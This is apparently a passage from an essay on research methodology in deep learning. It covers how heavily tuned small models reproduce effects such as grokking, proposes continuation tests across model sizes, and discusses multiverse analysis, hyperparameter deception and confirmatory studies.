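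Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a narrow explanation to show how easy it is to produce one. They rounded every weight in a grokking network to a whole number and counted the primes. The count rose along with test accuracy, although it used no test data. This happened because the weights start out small, so they round to 0 or 1, neither of which is prime, and they grow later in training. The result held up when averaged over ten seeds, which shows that an explanation can be repeatable and still be worthless.

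They recommend that researchers preregister their experiments by recording the hypothesis and method before seeing the results. They also ask researchers to report negative results and to describe fully where an effect appears, instead of demonstrating it under contrived conditions. Their checklist includes the question of how synthetic the conditions have to be to induce the phenomenon.

The claim that grokking is absent from realistic training now needs some qualification. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They reported a local kind of grokking, in which the loss on one group of training texts levels off and the model later improves on a related group of benchmark questions. They did not find ordinary grokking, in which the model memorizes most of the training data together and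 test performance rises later.

I think this result is weaker than it sounds. The study grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself largely produces a sharp rise at that checkpoint. The study also concentrated on the texts memorized earliest, which leaves the most room for a delay. The evidence from inside the model does not depend on the benchmark groups. Even after the loss on a text had settled, the components that processed it kept changing, and similar texts came to share more of them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalization in grammar instead, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. This is an analogue of grokking because the model trains on ordinary text and not on the test task.

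Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give simple settings more credit in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They compare them to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and which taught them what to look for in more complicated atoms. They respond to the complaint that such settings are too primitive compared with large language models by arguing that partial theories already help, for example in choosing learning rates for large models. But they also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory. This seems to me a reason to be cautious about heavily tuned settings.

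Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend models that are simpler still. In one of them, the output depends on the product of two weights, and each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small and then abruptly. Their product takes 2.3 units of time to get halfway to a target of 1 if the weights start at 0.1, and 4.6 if they start at 0.01. Nam and colleagues argue that an effect appearing in such a model shows that it needs only layers of multiplied weights, and no complicated data or logic.

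Producing an effect in a small setting supports the claim that it can occur in a simple system, even if it took heavy tuning. Miller's linear regression shows that grokking does not require a neural network, however odd the regression's initial weights are. But such a result does not show that the same cause produces the effect in large models. Smaller initial weights lengthen the delay in the two-weight model, whereas larger ones lengthen it in Liu's networks. A graph of test accuracy would show a late rise in both. Only the training accuracy, which also rises late in the two-weight model, reveals that the effects are different.

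### Justified tuning

Some tuning is unavoidable, since a small model often doesn't show the effect at the large model's exact settings. But the researcher needs evidence that the tuned setting is appropriate, beyond the fact that it produces the effect.

The best evidence is an independent reason why the setting can stand in for model size. For attention logits, a high learning rate had such a reason, because training failed at about the same logit value with high rates as with large models. No such reason has yet been given for enlarged initial weights, and Liu and colleagues say that standard initial weights are usually small enough for networks to generalize well. Anyone using enlarged weights as a substitute for model size would first have to show that this changes in larger networks.

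Specifying the signature before the search also helps. A team could write down, for instance, that the effect counts as present only if the loss rises in at least eight of ten seeds, a particular internal quantity rises first, and a particular remedy prevents it. Without such a record, the team can easily drop an element that doesn't match or move a threshold slightly. A look-alike can still pass with the signature fixed in advance, but it has to match more of the large model's behaviour.

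Reporting the whole grid of settings, including the failures, shows how unusual the successful setting is. An effect that appears across half the grid needs less explaining than one that appears in a single corner. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) maps such a grid for handwritten digits, with weight decay on one axis and the learning rate of the last layer on the other. When both are high, the network learns nothing useful. As they fall, it first learns normally, then groks, and finally only memorizes. A single successful run would not have shown that grokking lies between normal learning and failure to generalize.

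Finally, researchers can tune the small setting on some of the evidence and test it on evidence they did not use for tuning. Nam and colleagues describe a two-layer network that learned several skills one after another. They fitted their simple model to the first skill only, and it then predicted when the network would learn the others. The agreement would have been much weaker evidence if they had fitted the model to each skill separately.

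### A continuation test

The most direct check is to undo the tuning gradually while increasing the model's size. I call this a continuation test, after the mathematical methods that follow a solution as a parameter changes. If the tuning substitutes for size, larger models should need less of it, and the effect should persist as the setting returns to the value used in large models.

Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters fails late in training, and a team reproduces the failure in a model with 10 million parameters by multiplying the initial weights by 30. The large model used ordinary initial weights, a multiplier of 1. The team then trains ten seeds for each combination of four multipliers and three model sizes. The table gives the number of seeds that show the full signature in two hypothetical outcomes.

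| Multiplier | Outcome A: 10 million | A: 100 million | A: 1 billion | Outcome B: 10 million | B: 100 million | B: 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest model gives the same results in both outcomes, so running more seeds at that size could not distinguish them. The difference appears when the team lowers the multiplier and enlarges the model together. At 10 million parameters and a multiplier of 30, the count is 10 in both outcomes. At 100 million parameters and a multiplier of 10, it is 9 in outcome A and 2 in outcome B. At 1 billion parameters and a multiplier of 3, it is 9 in outcome A and 0 in outcome B.

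In outcome A, the multiplier at which half the seeds fail is about 17 for the smallest model, 5.5 for the next and 1.7 for the largest. It falls by a factor of about 3.2, or √10, each time the model becomes ten times larger:

threshold ≈ 17 / √(parameters / 10 million)

At 10 billion parameters, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.5. The large model's multiplier of 1 is above this threshold, so the model should fail with ordinary weights, as it did. In outcome B, the threshold stays between 10 and 30 at every size. Nothing suggests that it would fall to 1, so the large model probably failed for some other reason.

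If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation to train. The models with 1 billion parameters would then use 99% of the total. A team could avoid most of this computation by predicting the threshold from the two smaller sizes, then training the largest models only at settings just above and just below the predicted threshold. This would also test the prediction on a model size that wasn't used to make it.

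Outcome A is strong evidence, but one mechanism can replace another while the visible effect continues. Something like this happened with in-context learning, where function-vector heads became more important than induction heads as models grew. The team should therefore check the internal elements of the signature at every step, as well as whether training fails. Outcome B could also be misleading. For example, if larger models take longer to fail, runs of a fixed length would miss the failure.

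Liu and colleagues ran part of such a test. Grokking disappeared when they moved the initial weights back to their standard size, and adding data also reduced or removed it. But they did not enlarge the networks at the same time, and the effect also disappears from the smallest model in outcome A when the multiplier falls. Their result shows that grokking in these networks depends on the tuning, but not what would happen in much larger ones.

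*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests a grid of model sizes and task difficulties. The task is arithmetic modulo a prime, and larger primes make it harder. The study measured how long models took to memorize and to generalize, then extrapolated these times to predict that the range of sizes with consistent grokking would shrink as the prime grew, which it did. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, no model size in the grid showed a delay between memorizing and generalizing with all ten seeds. A researcher who had studied only a small prime and one well-chosen size could easily have overestimated how robust grokking is.

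### Multiverse analysis and hyperparameter deception

Psychologists explore forking paths with a multiverse analysis, in which they list the reasonable options for every choice and run the study under all combinations. Steegen and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 by applying it to a study that had linked women's menstrual cycles and relationship status to their politics. The result depended heavily on the choices, especially on who counted as single.

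*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) explains why preregistration does not replace this. In a preregistered study, researchers honestly follow one set of choices, but they do not learn what other choices would have produced.

Machine learning has the same problem with hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where searching one range of settings supports a conclusion and searching another supports its opposite. The researchers repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms on small photographs. When they tuned only the learning rate, plain gradient descent beat Adam. When they also tuned Adam's ε, the small constant in its denominator,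 the two did equally well. The differences in the original comparison were statistically significant, so significance did not rule out hyperparameter deception.

Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can run any search within a limited amount of computing time and show only the results it chooses. A conclusion is safe if no such demon could also have led the researcher to the opposite one. They prove that a modified form of random search can meet this standard, but note that it guarantees only that conclusions are consistent, not that they are true. A search in a small model could therefore meet the standard and still reliably find an effect that only resembles the one in large models.

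*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) compared the same algorithms across a wide range of learning rates and values of ε. Gradient descent with momentum won over a large middle range of learning rates, and Adam won at low ones. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation and ε almost none. Cooper's team found a different result, perhaps because they compared the best setting for each algorithm, while Bell's team mapped average behaviour across the whole range. Bell's team acknowledge that a more thorough search for the best settings could have found a modest benefit from tuning ε.

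They could not train a network at every combination, so they fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the runs that would most reduce uncertainty about the whole range, whereas most tuning programs choose settings that are likely to do well. Choosing runs this way would also help in a small reproduction, because a search aimed at finding the effect gives very little information about where it is absent.

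In a second study, on how the number of examples per training step affects test accuracy, 9 of their 224 runs failed to converge. They excluded another 115 that had not reached 99% accuracy on the training data. The choice of cutoff could itself have affected the result, but they reported it, so readers can question it.

Some of this is already normal practice. Wortsman's team published its results for all seven learning rates, and several of the studies of small transformers used ten seeds or more. Researchers less often explain why they chose the range they searched. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) asks them to do so, and argues that reproducing a result is necessary but not enough. A look-alike effect can also be reproduced by anyone who copies its settings.

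### Exploration and confirmation

One objection is that such rules would prevent discoveries. Researchers often don't know what an effect depends on until they have spent weeks changing settings, so a signature written down on the first day would probably be wrong.

Gelman and Loken largely agree. They say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their projects. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) likewise treats forking paths as part of open-ended exploration. Where new data are easy to collect, Gelman and Loken propose exploring freely and then running a separate confirmatory study with a fixed protocol. They describe a team led by Brian Nosek that found a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated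 the experiment on a large new sample before publishing. The team estimated that the repeat had a 99% chance of detecting the effect if it was real, but the repeat did not find it.

Small networks are well suited to confirmatory studies, since a new sample requires only another training run. A team can tune as much as it likes, then freeze the setting, the signature and the threshold, and run new seeds. New seeds are equivalent to new participants in a psychology study, so running them can only reveal whether the original result was due to chance. To detect a different phenomenon that resembles the one in the large model, the confirmatory study has to leave the tuned setting. It could use a larger model with less tuning, or test a prediction about the large run that wasn't used in the tuning.
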